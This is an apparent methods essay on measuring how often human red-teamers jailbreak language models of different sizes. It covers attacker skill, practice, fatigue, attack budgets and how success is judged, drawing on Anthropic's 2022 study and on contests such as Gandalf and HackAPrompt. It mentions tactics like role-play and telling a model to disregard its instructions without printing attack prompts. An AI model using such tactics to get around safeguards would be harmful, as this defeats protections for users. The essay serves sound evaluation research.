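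The equation also leaves out practice, treating a worker's first attack and five-hundredth attack alike. This would matter little if the software drew models at random from all three sizes throughout, because workers would have been similarly practiced when attacking each size. It could matter a lot if the sizes came at different times, and outsiders can't add practice to the equation without knowing the order of the attacks.

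Finally, the equation assumes that one conversation doesn't affect the next, beyond what the worker's average and stated plan capture. A worker who met several refusals might be more cautious in the next conversation, even if a different model was answering. This would tend to make the models' results more alike and hide part of a real size trend.

### When skill matters more on one model

In an invented example, experts succeed in 60% of their attacks on a small model and 55% on a large one, while novices succeed in 30% and 5%. The large model is harder for both groups, but unequal skill can reverse the measured trend if experts mostly attack the large model and novices mostly attack the small one. A single level of skill per person may not be enough, because the gap between experts and novices is 30 percentage points on the small model and 50 on the large one.

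| Experts' share of attacks (invented) | Success on small model | Success on large model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on small, 80% on large | 36% | 45% | +9 points |
| 20% on both | 36% | 15% | −21 points |
| 50% on both | 45% | 30% | −15 points |
| 80% on both | 54% | 45% | −9 points |

In the first row, success appears to rise with size because experts made most of the attacks on the large model. The overall success rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 for the small model and 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 5 = 45 for the large one, even though experts and non-experts each succeeded less often against the large model. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Randomly assigning red-teamers to models makes it unlikely, because both models would then get about the same share of experts.

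Keeping the shares of experts and novices equal across model sizes determines the direction of the trend but not the size of the drop. The drop ranges from 9 to 21 points in the last three rows, and from 5 to 25 if the pool is all experts or all novices. Each figure is correct for a different group of attackers, so researchers who report a size trend have to specify who the attackers were.

Suppose an analyst has the unbalanced data from the first row, with equally many attacks on each model, and adjusts for expertise by assuming that the gap between experts and novices is the same on both models. The analyst would estimate that attack success drops by 15 points from the small model to the large one. This is much better than the apparent rise of 9, but the gap is actually 30 points on the small model and 50 on the large one, and the average drop of 15 hides how little protection the large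 model offers against experts. The 2022 analysis makes the same assumption about its workers, so its published results would not show it if the best red-teamers did about as well against every RLHF size and the trend came from everyone else.

The choice of average matters for the same reason. Averaging over attacks gives someone with 600 attacks twenty times the weight of someone with 30, so in the 2022 study the result mostly describes the 50 or so prolific workers. Averaging each person's results first and then averaging across people weights everyone equally, including people whose results are noisy because they made few attacks. If the two averages show different trends across model sizes, the prolific workers probably respond to model size differently from the others.

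### Why thousands of attacks can carry little information

Attacks by the same person tend to succeed or fail together because they share that person's skill and habits. An analyst who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the result. If people make equal numbers of attacks, the standard correction is:

effective number of attacks = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks by the same person. Suppose 50 people make 46 attacks each on one model, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 45 × 0.1 = 5.5, so the 2,300 attacks give about as much information as 420 independent ones. If a third of them succeed, the standard error of the success rate is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if all the attacks were independent. The 13B RLHF model in the 2022 study received a similar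 number of attacks, 2,292. Ganguli and colleagues did not report ρ, and their workers made very unequal numbers of attacks, which usually reduces the effective number of attacks further.

More attacks from the same people help very little. If each of the 50 people made twice as many attacks, the effective number of attacks would rise only from about 420 to 455, and it could never exceed 500 however many more they made. Recruiting another 50 people who make 46 attacks each would double it to about 840.

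Clustering adds less error when the same people attack both sizes. With the same figures, the standard error of the difference between two sizes is about 3.3 points if a different group of 50 people attacks each size. It is about 1.3 points if one group of 50 makes 46 attacks per person on each size, because each person's general skill cancels out. If the effect of size also varies between people, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 1.9 points. This is a strong statistical argument for a crossover design, provided that carryover is small.

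Analysts can account for clustering without a formula by resampling whole people instead of individual attacks when they compute confidence intervals. Published intervals do not always account for clustering. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time in scenarios where agents used tools, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts. The whole contest had 271,588 attempts, an average of 585 per entrant. If entrants differ in skill, a third of those attempts, spread over a few hundred people, provide much less information than 90,000 independent ones.

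### Contests where red-teamers choose their targets

Public contests attract far more attacks than most research budgets can pay for, but they usually let people decide what to attack. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which entrants could pick any of three models for each of ten challenges. The organizers gave double points for success against ChatGPT because they had found it harder to attack. This rule gave confident entrants a reason to choose ChatGPT and others a reason to avoid it, so differences in success between the models could partly reflect who chose to attack each one.

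*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger contest, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models over a month. The organizers hid the models' names, but some models still received more attempts than others. Gray Swan (2025), the security company that hosted the contest, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 118,905 attempts, of which 1.61% succeeded, and Llama 3.1 405B received 57,382, of which 5.89% succeeded.

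The scoring may explain the imbalance. The main leaderboard counted unique breaks, so entrants gained nothing there by making a model misbehave in the same way twice. The best strategy was to move on from models that broke quickly and keep trying on resistant ones. If less skilled entrants gave up on the resistant models, the remaining attempts on those models came from a more skilled group, and the success rates understate how much the models differ. The top five entrants tied at 924 unique breaks, which suggests that they had run out of new combinations of model and misbehavior. The models' resistance to these entrants can be compared only by the number of attempts they needed.

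The contest added OpenAI's o3 near the end, after entrants had spent weeks practicing on other models, and it received just 13,958 attempts. Zou and colleagues warn that its late arrival may have inflated its success rate of 2.50%.

These problems limit what the contest can show about size. Zou and colleagues found little relationship between model size and resistance, and point out that GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant. Attacks succeeded 2.58% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 2.41% on GPT-4o. Both models received around 100,000 attempts, so a large difference in effort seems unlikely, but the contest did not match the attackers' skill across the two models. The models also differ in training. The result is good evidence against assuming that a bigger model is automatically safer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size the way a series of models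 with the same training can.

Dziemian and colleagues took more care over the choice of target in their 2026 contest. Each entrant saw the models under different random names, listed alphabetically, and the first on the list was the default, so the default was effectively random across entrants. However, entrants could switch models whenever they liked, so equally skilled people may not have attacked each model for equally long. The organizers also did not add GPT-5.1 until the second of the two main waves.

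The researchers argue that the differences in success mostly reflect the models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and success rates showed no clear relationship with the number of attackers. This is some reassurance that a few models did not get nearly all the attention. But models with similar numbers of attackers may still have faced different levels of skill, and the researchers acknowledge that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence. They identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and in four of these groups, one person submitted every attack. The attacks in the largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Several success rates might have been different if the inventor of those attacks had skipped the contest or spent the time on one model.

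Organizers could keep the scale of a contest and still get a fair comparison if they required every entrant to start with a fixed number of attempts on randomly assigned models and used those attempts for the comparison. Entrants could then choose models freely to search for new weaknesses.

### Estimating skill and resistance together

When assignment was uneven, a statistical model can estimate each attacker's skill and each model's resistance at the same time. The idea resembles chess ratings, in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), an online game in which players try to get language models to say particular words, uses a version of the Elo system from chess:

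log-odds of success = player's skill − model's strength − prompt's strength

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each round has one player, one model and one prompt, and the prompt has its own term to distinguish a difficult target from a resistant model. Estimating models and prompts separately also requires less data. With 20 models and 100 prompts, for example, the system needs 120 ratings instead of one for each of the 2,000 pairs. The ratings change after every round, so a player's rating can rise as they improve with practice.

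Like the 2022 analysis, this system assumes that skill counts equally against every model, but in log-odds instead of points. In the invented example, experts' success fell from 60% on the small model to 55% on the large one. The same change in log-odds would take novices from 30% to 26%, but they actually succeeded only 5% of the time on the large model. The ratings would not show that the larger model is far better at stopping novices than experts, which is the most important fact about the two models.

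Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, offers a way around this. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty, much like the chess ratings. A more flexible form also gives each question a discrimination, a number that multiplies ability and is high when strong students do much better on the question than weak ones. In red teaming, attackers take the place of students, and language models the place of questions. In the invented example, the gap between experts and novices is 1.25 in log-odds on the small model and 3.15 on the large one, so the large model's discrimination would be about two and a half times as high.

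Researchers have recently applied these methods to AI safety, but mostly with language models as the test-takers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a Rasch model to predict how often a fixed collection of attacks would succeed on a new model. Predictions based on the new model's responses to just five prompts were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points under one of the judges. Both studies describe models and test items, but neither has a term for the skill of a person who adapts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends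 for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts success from the capability gap between attacker and target, but its attackers are AI models.

No statistical model can separate skill from size if the two never vary independently. If only experts attack the large model and only novices attack the small one, the results could mean that the large model is resistant and its attackers are strong, or that the large model is weak and its attackers are ordinary. Separating skill from size requires some people to attack more than one size, and estimating discrimination (how much an attacker's skill affects success) requires both strong and weak attackers on each size. The 2022 data may meet these conditions for the RLHF models. If so, an outsider could use the public file to test whether skill mattered more at 52B than at 2.7B, although the answer would depend largely on the 50 or so people who made most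 of the attacks.

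## Recording changes of tactics, practice, fatigue and effort

Red-teamers drop an approach after a refusal, carry a method that worked into the next conversation, and sometimes tire or quit. Statistical estimates of skill usually ignore these changes and treat each person as the same attacker throughout. Any of these changes can distort the trend in attack success across model sizes if it happens more with one size than another, or if people reach one size later in their practice. Final success rates don't show which changes occurred, so a study has to log what people did as well as how often they succeeded.

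| Timescale | What changes | Effect on a measured drop in success with size | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a conversation | People switch to better tactics after refusals | Shrinks the drop if larger models refuse more | Every message and reply in order, with a tactic label for each message |
| Within a conversation | People soften requests or give up after refusals | Enlarges the drop if larger models refuse more | Number of turns, abandoned tries and the reason for stopping |
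| Between conversations | People improve with practice | Shrinks the drop if they meet large models later, enlarges it if they meet them earlier | The order of each person's conversations and the model in each |
| Over weeks | Methods spread, people join or leave, and researchers revise the task | Either direction, depending on which size people attack later | Dates, and versions of the models, instructions and pay |

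### Within a conversation

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) measured how success changes as a conversation goes on. The researchers asked crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies over 14 messages, seven from each side. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the log-odds of an unsafe reply from factors including the chatbot, the worker's experience and the reply's position in the conversation.

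The log-odds that independent raters would call a reply unsafe rose by 0.14 with each message in the conversation. The odds therefore grew by about 15% per message, and more than fivefold between the chatbot's first reply and its last. If 5% of first replies were unsafe, about 22% of last replies would be.

Xu and colleagues think that workers were discovering the weak points of the particular chatbot they were talking to. However, the workers' messages also became more offensive as conversations went on, and the chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages, compared with 12.9% of inoffensive ones. Some of the rise in offensive replies could therefore have come from workers escalating, even if they learned nothing about the chatbot.

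The regression allows chatbots to differ in overall safety but gives one rate of improvement for all. A size comparison needs a separate rate for each model, because people may take longer to find a large model's weak points. If they typically need three turns on a small model and six on a large one, a study with four-turn conversations will record mostly failures on the large model. Ten-turn conversations might show little difference between the two.

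Labelling the tactic in every message would help distinguish between learning and escalation. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelling on a large scale is practical. Its data come from Gandalf, an online game where players try to make a language model reveal a password. The researchers defined nine overlapping categories of tactic, such as asking directly, asking for partial information, persuasion and disguising the request. They labelled only 100 to 200 prompts by hand for each category and trained a simple classifier to label the rest.

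The labels showed that the best tactic depends on the model's job. Telling the model to disregard its instructions worked much more often when its job was to summarize text than when it was a general chatbot. Pfister and colleagues used only the last prompt in each session for this comparison, so it shows which tactics eventually worked but not what players tried earlier. Measuring adaptation requires labels for the earlier prompts too.

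With a full set of labels, an analyst can count how often people responded to a refusal by repeating the request, rephrasing it, changing tactic, asking for something milder or stopping. The counts should be per refusal rather than per conversation, because people will change tactics more often in conversations with a model that refuses more, even if they react to each refusal in the same way. If 20% of refusals by a small model and 40% of refusals by a large one end the conversation, people are giving up more readily on the large model, and some of its apparent resistance may come from attacks they never tried.

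Switching to a milder request needs its own label. Otherwise, a red-teamer who gives up on a seriously harmful request and gets a mildly rude reply will appear to have found a better tactic.

Outsiders could label Anthropic's public transcripts in this way. But the transcripts have only one harmlessness score per conversation, so outsiders would need another way to score responses to tell whether a change of tactic helped.

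Whole conversations are worth keeping for reasons besides adaptation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse red-teaming datasets, and conclude that risks arise over several turns as well as from single prompts. If a dataset includes only the successful prompt, readers can't see the steps that led to it.

### Between conversations

Practice also helps from one conversation to the next. In Xu and colleagues' data, each task a worker had already done added 0.04 to the log-odds of an unsafe reply, so ten more tasks raised the odds by about half. The researchers separated this effect from the tendency of more successful workers to do more tasks. At the same level of experience, workers who would eventually do ten more tasks than others had odds about 80% higher. This difference already appeared in workers' first tasks, so practice on earlier tasks can't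 explain it.

The researchers suggest that people who work out how to trick the chatbot are more likely to come back. A simple comparison of experienced workers with newcomers would therefore overstate the benefit of practice. When each person always attacks the same model, this selective return can also distort a size trend, as it can in open contests, because only the best attackers may keep returning to the large model.

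The Gandalf game shows how strong this kind of selection can be. In late 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a version of it for just over five weeks, with 15,448 players and 279,675 prompts. They randomly assigned each player to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4, and to one of three tasks for the model: general chat, summarizing text or discussing a single topic. Players moved to a harder level when they entered the correct password, and could stop at any time.

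The second level's only defense was a short set of instructions to the model. A later level kept these instructions and added a filter that blocked messages and replies containing certain words. The filter can only make the password harder to get, so the same attackers should have failed more often on the later level. But with GPT-4o-mini as the summarizer, 81% of players failed without the filter and only 55% failed with it.

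Players reached the filtered level only if they had beaten the unfiltered one. Those who remained were probably better attackers, already had a method that worked against the instructions, and may have been more determined. A smaller share of players failed at the filtered level, which makes the stronger defense look weaker. But as expected, successful players needed more prompts with the filter, 17.5 on average compared with 9.8 without it.

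Selection also differed between models. In the summarizing game, 47% of players who tried the second level with GPT-4 passed it, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini. The players who attacked GPT-4o-mini on later levels were therefore a more selected group. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this selection probably depends on the model, and that later levels can be compared across models only by how much security they add to the second level.

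Researchers comparing model sizes can avoid most of this problem by letting people move on to the next model whether or not they succeed. The analysis should also include everyone who started on a model, even those who left after one message. If the software saves a conversation only when the person rates it at the end, the data will omit the people who gave up, and may omit more of them for the large model.

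### Pay and template attacks

Payment influences how people use what they have learned. Workers paid per set of conversations can earn more by learning to finish faster, even if they don't learn to attack the model any better. In Anthropic's study, Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues found that they could finish at least two sets an hour. Someone who sped up from two sets an hour to three would raise their hourly pay from $15–19 to $22.50–28.50.

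Some workers reused templates to finish more tasks. If larger models have learned to refuse that kind of request, hundreds of near-copies will exaggerate the trend in attack success across model sizes. If the template works equally well on every size, the copies will dilute any trend in the other attacks. In both cases the worker is hardly adapting, so these attacks behave like a fixed attack set within a human red-teaming dataset.

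An analyst can use the public file to group each worker's nearly identical messages and check whether the groups are spread evenly across model sizes. Counting each group once per model and recalculating the trend would show how much the trend depends on templates.

Practice also doesn't guarantee that a crowd will find a model's main weaknesses. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, missed the role-play attack. If a crowd's success rate levels off after several weeks, people may have exhausted the methods they know while an easy one remains undiscovered. Any difference in success rate between two model sizes at that point applies only to the methods the crowd knew.

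### Over weeks

Changes over weeks are hard to interpret because the attackers and the models often change together. In an early example, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would wrongly mark as safe. After each round they trained a new classifier on the successful messages, and in the next round workers had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

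Workers could earn five points per session and had two tries at each point. Their average score fell steeply over three rounds, but their messages became more likely to get past the original classifier, which never changed:

| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages that passed the original classifier | Messages that passed every classifier in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
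| 2 | 2.56 | 75.8% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 18.3% |

The score measures how well workers did against that round's classifiers, so the drop in score doesn't mean they became worse attackers. Having to beat two classifiers explains little of the drop, since fewer than 1% of messages got past the latest classifier but not the original. The retrained classifiers were harder to fool. Workers responded by changing their language. The share of successful messages with profanity fell from 2.6% in the first round to 1.2% in the third, and the share containing "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

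The rising success against the original classifier suggests that workers were learning, but it could also reflect changes in who took part or a growing share of mildly offensive or inoffensive messages, since the percentages cover every message sent and these also pass. All the classifiers had the same architecture, so the results concern retraining rather than model size.

In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues asked workers to continue an existing conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. The average score rose to 2.89, although workers faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. The new task gave workers more ways to attack, because a reply can be offensive in light of what came before it. In a study of model sizes, a similar change to the task could easily be mistaken for a difference between the models tested before and after it.

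The unchanged classifier suggests that size comparisons would benefit from keeping one reference model in use throughout and assigning everyone to it from time to time. Suppose success against the reference model rises from 30% in March to 40% in May. If people attacked the small model in March and the large one in May, the large model faced more effective attackers, and an analyst can correct for their improvement. The correction assumes that practice helps equally against every model, which may not be true if the large model resists the methods people have learned.

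This kind of correction is impossible without dates or a reference model. Xu and colleagues list how often each of their chatbots gave offensive replies during data collection, but caution against evaluating the chatbots by these figures because the workers' skill and experience varied over time. One chatbot with a safety classifier was offensive in 9.9% of its 5,268 replies, while another with a different classifier was offensive in 22.4% of its 881 replies. The difference could come from the classifiers or from who attacked each chatbot and when.

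Researchers should also log their own mistakes and repairs. For the first three weeks of the Gandalf trial, the model's instructions on one of the harder levels contained a second, incorrect password. Pfister and colleagues believe the bug had little effect, though they did not test this. They assigned players to models at random, so the bug should have affected all three models about equally. If they had tested one model at a time, the bug could have altered the results for only one of them.

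### Fatigue

Tired red-teamers might write lazier attacks, reuse old ones or give up sooner. Fatigue would lower success at every size if people attack the models in random order. It would exaggerate any decline in success with model size if large models are more tiring to attack, for instance because they refuse more often and conversations take longer.

There is little direct evidence that fatigue reduces red-teamers' success. In Xu and colleagues' study, success rose with the number of tasks a worker had done, so practice outweighed any fatigue on average. But workers could stop whenever they liked, and the most tired probably did. The regression also fits a straight line in log-odds, so it could miss a rise over the first few tasks followed by a decline.

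The public data from Anthropic's study apparently doesn't include the time or order of attacks, so nobody can use it to settle the question by comparing a worker's first hour with their fifth. The number of attacks per worker is a poor substitute, because workers who made hundreds may be the ones who tire least.

Ganguli and colleagues report that red-teamers enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. Their detailed figures are for reviewers, who read and rated finished conversations. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 survey responses, with average ratings of 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings suggest that the task did not harm reviewers' well-being, but they are little evidence of whether attackers became less effective over a long session.

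Specialists in content moderation advised the researchers to pay workers for their time instead of setting quotas, because quotas can add stress. Anthropic paid the reviewers this way, but not most of the attackers. The researchers also encouraged workers to take breaks and to alternate with less upsetting tasks. Both measures protect workers, and breaks can also help researchers measure fatigue if they record when people stop and start.

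Fatigue and practice should leave different patterns in attack success, because people recover from fatigue after a rest but keep most of what they have learned. If success falls towards the end of each session and recovers the next day, fatigue is a likely cause. If it rises from day to day, people are probably learning. To see whether either effect distorts the trend across model sizes, an analyst can compare each person's success at different points in a session and test whether the change is larger on some model sizes than on others.

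### Measuring the effort behind a success

A success rate counts someone who succeeds on the first try the same as someone who succeeds on the fiftieth. Recording the number of tries shows the difference, but researchers have to decide how to handle people who never succeed.

Pfister and colleagues report two measures. The attacker failure rate is the share of players who stop without getting the password, and attacks per exploit is the average number of prompts from players who succeed. On the level with the most detailed instructions, in the general-chat game, the results were:

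| Model | Players who failed | Prompts per successful player |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 35.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 33.9 |

GPT-4 stopped the most players, but those who beat it needed slightly fewer prompts than those who beat GPT-4o-mini. Players who would have needed 60 or 80 prompts against GPT-4 may have quit, so the average would include only the quicker ones. In another part of the game, attacks per exploit fell to 2.0 for GPT-4o-mini with every defense switched on, although 83% of players failed. Successes were so rare that this figure may come from one or two people.

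The three models also show no clear trend with size. OpenAI has not published their sizes, though Pfister and colleagues believe GPT-4 is the largest. GPT-4 had the highest failure rate with detailed instructions in all three versions of the game, but GPT-4o-mini had the highest with short instructions.

A better measure of effort includes the tries of people who failed. In this invented example, 100 people attack each model:

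| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| People who succeed | 60 | 20 |
| Average tries by people who succeed | 5 | 5 |
| Average tries by people who give up | 10 | 10 |
| All tries divided by successes | 11.7 | 45 |

The models look equally easy to break if we count only the red-teamers who succeeded. When we include everyone's attempts, each success against the large model takes almost four times as much work as one against the smaller model.

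Analysts can get more detail by calculating the chance of success at each try. For example, they divide the number of red-teamers who succeed on their tenth try by the number who make a tenth try, which leaves out anyone who quit earlier. Medical researchers use the same approach for patients who leave a trial early. It assumes that people who quit would have done as well as those who continued, which is doubtful because people often quit when they are doing badly. Analysts can also calculate the result as if nobody who quit would have succeeded. If attack success changes with model size under both assumptions, quitting is unlikely to have caused the trend.

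Time is another way to measure effort. For its Llama 2 models in 2023, Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a violating response. This measure includes time spent on failures, and readers can understand it without knowing how the researchers defined an attempt. But red-teamers can raise it by making small changes to one successful prompt, so researchers need to count distinct successes.

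Reply speed can also distort time-based measures such as successes per hour. Suppose a person takes a minute to write each message, a small model answers in 5 seconds and a large one in 30 seconds. The person can make about 55 tries an hour on the small model and 40 on the large one. If every try has a 5% chance of success on both, attacks on the large model will have 28% fewer successes per hour just because it replies more slowly. Recording waiting time separately from reading and writing time avoids this error.

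### How the attack budget changes a trend

The number of tries also determines how large a difference between models looks. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose the chance per try is 10% on a small model and 5% on a large one:

| Tries allowed | Small model | Large model | Gap |
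|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 18 points |
| 13 | 75% | 49% | 26 points |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 7 points |

The models are the same in every row. The gap between their success rates is widest at about 13 tries and shrinks as both rates approach 100%. Two careful studies of the same models could therefore report different size trends, one large and one small, if they allowed different numbers of tries. The expected number of tries to the first success stays at 10 for the small model and 20 for the large one, so it is a more consistent measure of the difference.

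Unequal effort can nearly remove the gap in attack success between model sizes, or widen it. If red-teamers make 10 tries on the small model and 20 on the large one, they succeed 65% of the time on the small model and 64% on the large one. If they make 20 tries on the small model but give up after 5 on the large one, the rates are 88% and 23%.

Dinan and colleagues' task allowed two tries per point, which permits a rough test of the formula. Given the share of messages that passed every classifier, the formula predicts average scores of 4.67, 2.63 and 1.66 for the first three rounds, close to the actual 4.56, 2.56 and 1.60. For the fourth round, where 76.8% of messages passed, it predicts about 4.7, but the actual average was 2.89, so the pass rate and the average score may not cover the same attempts.

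Over longer runs, a person's tries are not independent. People learn from each reply, which raises their chance of success on later tries. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with each try, someone has a 49% chance of succeeding within ten tries, compared with 18% if it stays at 2%. People also get stuck on one idea, and then another try adds less to their overall chance of success than the formula predicts. Both tendencies may vary with model size, since a model that explains its refusals gives attackers more to learn from than one that repeats a stock reply.

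Goals also differ in difficulty. Suppose each try against the large model has a 10% chance of success on half the goals and no chance on the rest. The average is still 5%, but after 50 tries per goal, people will have succeeded on about 50% of goals, instead of the 92% expected if every goal had a 5% chance. Extrapolating from the average success per try would make the model look much less safe than it is.

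In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, for example, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An AI judge found no successes when the model gave one response per request, but found at least one success for half of the requests when it gave 100 responses to each.

If all the requests were equally difficult, each response would have about a 0.7% chance of success, and collecting 200 responses per request would raise the share of successful requests to 75%. If half the requests never succeeded, however often they were repeated, the share would stay near 50%. Researchers can distinguish these cases by recording which requests succeed and how often, but not from the overall rate alone.

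Nguyen and colleagues also show that a change in budget can reverse a comparison. They tested two automated attacks on Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model. One placed each request in a fictional scenario and got a single response. The other repeatedly rewrote each request, with up to 25 responses across five separate searches, and its success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses and limited the rewriting attack to one search, its success rate was 50 points lower than the other attack's. They changed the number of searches and responses together, so they can't tell how much each contributed to the reversal.

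They recommend giving attacks matched response budgets, but note that equal numbers of responses may still require unequal amounts of computing. Equal numbers of tries may also take unequal amounts of human effort, so researchers comparing model sizes should set the same limits on tries for every size and record active time. They can then report success for each model after 1, 5, 20 and 50 tries, using the recorded attempts instead of the formula.

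## Judging whether an attack succeeded

Every attack success rate depends on who or what decides which attacks succeeded. Red-teamers can judge their own attacks, other people can read the transcripts, or an automated scorer can score them. Anthropic's 2022 study used all three methods, and its two main measures showed different trends for RLHF models. Harmlessness scores improved as the models grew, while red-teamers' ratings of their own success stayed flat. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether a study finds a size trend.

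| Judge | Main advantage | How it can distort a size trend |
|---|---|---|
| The red-teamer | Knows what the attack was trying to achieve | May accept smaller lapses from a model that refuses often |
| Other people | Can rate all sizes blind, by one written rule | May lack the expertise to check a more capable model's answers |
| Automated scorer | Can score every transcript | May make more mistakes on one size's responses than on another's |

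### Red-teamers' ratings of themselves

Red-teamers know what they wanted from a conversation, which other readers may have to guess, but they rate success by their own standards. A red-teamer who wanted an insult may give the top rating to a mild one. An answer that would alarm most readers may get a low rating from someone who wanted dangerous instructions. Because the 2022 ratings clustered at 0 and 4, the average rating mostly reflects how many attacks the workers saw as clear successes or clear failures.

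Ganguli and colleagues also tried asking workers how harmful and actionable the responses were. These ratings could have shown whether larger models' failures were more serious, but the researchers saw no clear signals and did not report the results.

### How well people agree

After collecting the attacks, the researchers had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale from 0 to 4. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which compares how often pairs of raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

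κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A Fleiss's kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 and 4 as successes and the rest as failures. Some increase is unsurprising, because on the five-point scale kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 4. Among the reviewers alone, kappa for success or failure was 0.55, the highest the researchers found.

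If 35% of ratings are successes, about the share that attackers reported, two raters would agree by chance 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 then means that the raters disagreed on about 23% of transcripts, and 0.55 means that they disagreed on about 20%.

Attackers agreed with reviewers less than reviewers agreed with one another. Three of the six possible pairs among the four raters include the attacker, and kappa for those pairs must have averaged roughly 0.43 to bring the overall kappa down to 0.49.

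Disagreement of this kind makes a size trend look smaller. If raters' errors were independent and equally common for every model, these kappas would imply that attackers' ratings shrink a true difference to a little under 60% of its size. A 20-point drop in success would look like a drop of about 12 points, which should still be visible with a standard error of about 3 points, as in the earlier example with 50 red-teamers per size. Random disagreement could therefore hide a small size trend in the 2022 self-ratings, but hiding a large one would probably require errors that differ between sizes.

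The reviewers' ratings can't show whether attackers' standards changed with model size, because all 1,000 transcripts came from 52B models, with none from the 2.7B or 13B models. Half came from the prompted model and half from the RLHF model, so the ratings could still show whether attackers were more generous to one type than the other. If attackers' ratings exceeded reviewers' ratings by more on the RLHF model, attackers had probably lowered their standards for it. Anthropic could run this test, but the documentation for the public file lists the reviewers' topic tags and not their ratings.

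Outside ratings also depend on who gives them. *STAR* (2024) compared ratings of red-teaming dialogues by annotators who did and did not belong to the demographic group that the attack concerned. In-group annotators judged that the model had definitely or probably broken a rule in 45% of dialogues, compared with 38% for out-group annotators. For hate speech, the figures were 50% and 40%. If different people rate each model size, a difference between raters could be mistaken for an effect of size.

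Annotators may also lack the expertise to judge an answer. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers could evaluate answers about weapons or chemistry. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with factual claims, because an annotator who can tell whether code would work may still accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. This could bias a size comparison if larger models write more convincing nonsense, or if they give correct technical answers that a layperson can't distinguish from a small model's mistakes.

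### Why the ratings stayed flat while the scores improved

In the 2022 data, attacks that workers rated as more successful tended to have lower harmlessness scores, but the scores varied widely at every rating. The two measures could therefore diverge, and there are at least three plausible reasons why they did for RLHF models.

Workers may have lowered their standards when success became rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) showed that people often widen a category when examples of it become scarce. Participants began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect and paid them to resist it. Similarly, a red-teamer might give a 3 to a merely rude reply after a long run of refusals.

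People can also become stricter when examples are scarce. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the dot experiment with many studies, mostly on visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when they are rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognize cancerous cells, whether people become stricter or more lenient can depend on whether they are told after each decision if they were right. Rarity alone therefore doesn't establish that the 2022 workers became more lenient.

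If the software chose a new model for each conversation, workers would have applied the same lowered standard to models of every size, and the trend across sizes should still have appeared. Lower standards could have hidden it only if workers adjusted them during a conversation in response to that model's refusals, or if they attacked one model for a long time. Workers also reported less success against rejection-sampling models than against the other types, so any adjustment in their standards was too small to hide that difference.

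The scores may instead have made the RLHF models look more harmless than they were. RLHF training also rewards responses that score well only because the preference model is wrong about them. Picking the best-scoring responses out of sixteen has a similar effect. If differences in their scores are half due to real harmlessness and half due to random error, half of the improvement in score will be error. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected the RLHF models to do well on this measure by design.

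This circularity doesn't automatically produce a trend with size. The rejection-sampling models also benefited from selection by a preference model, but their scores stayed flat. Circularity could explain the RLHF trend only if the benefit grew with size, for example because larger models learned more of what their preference models rewarded.

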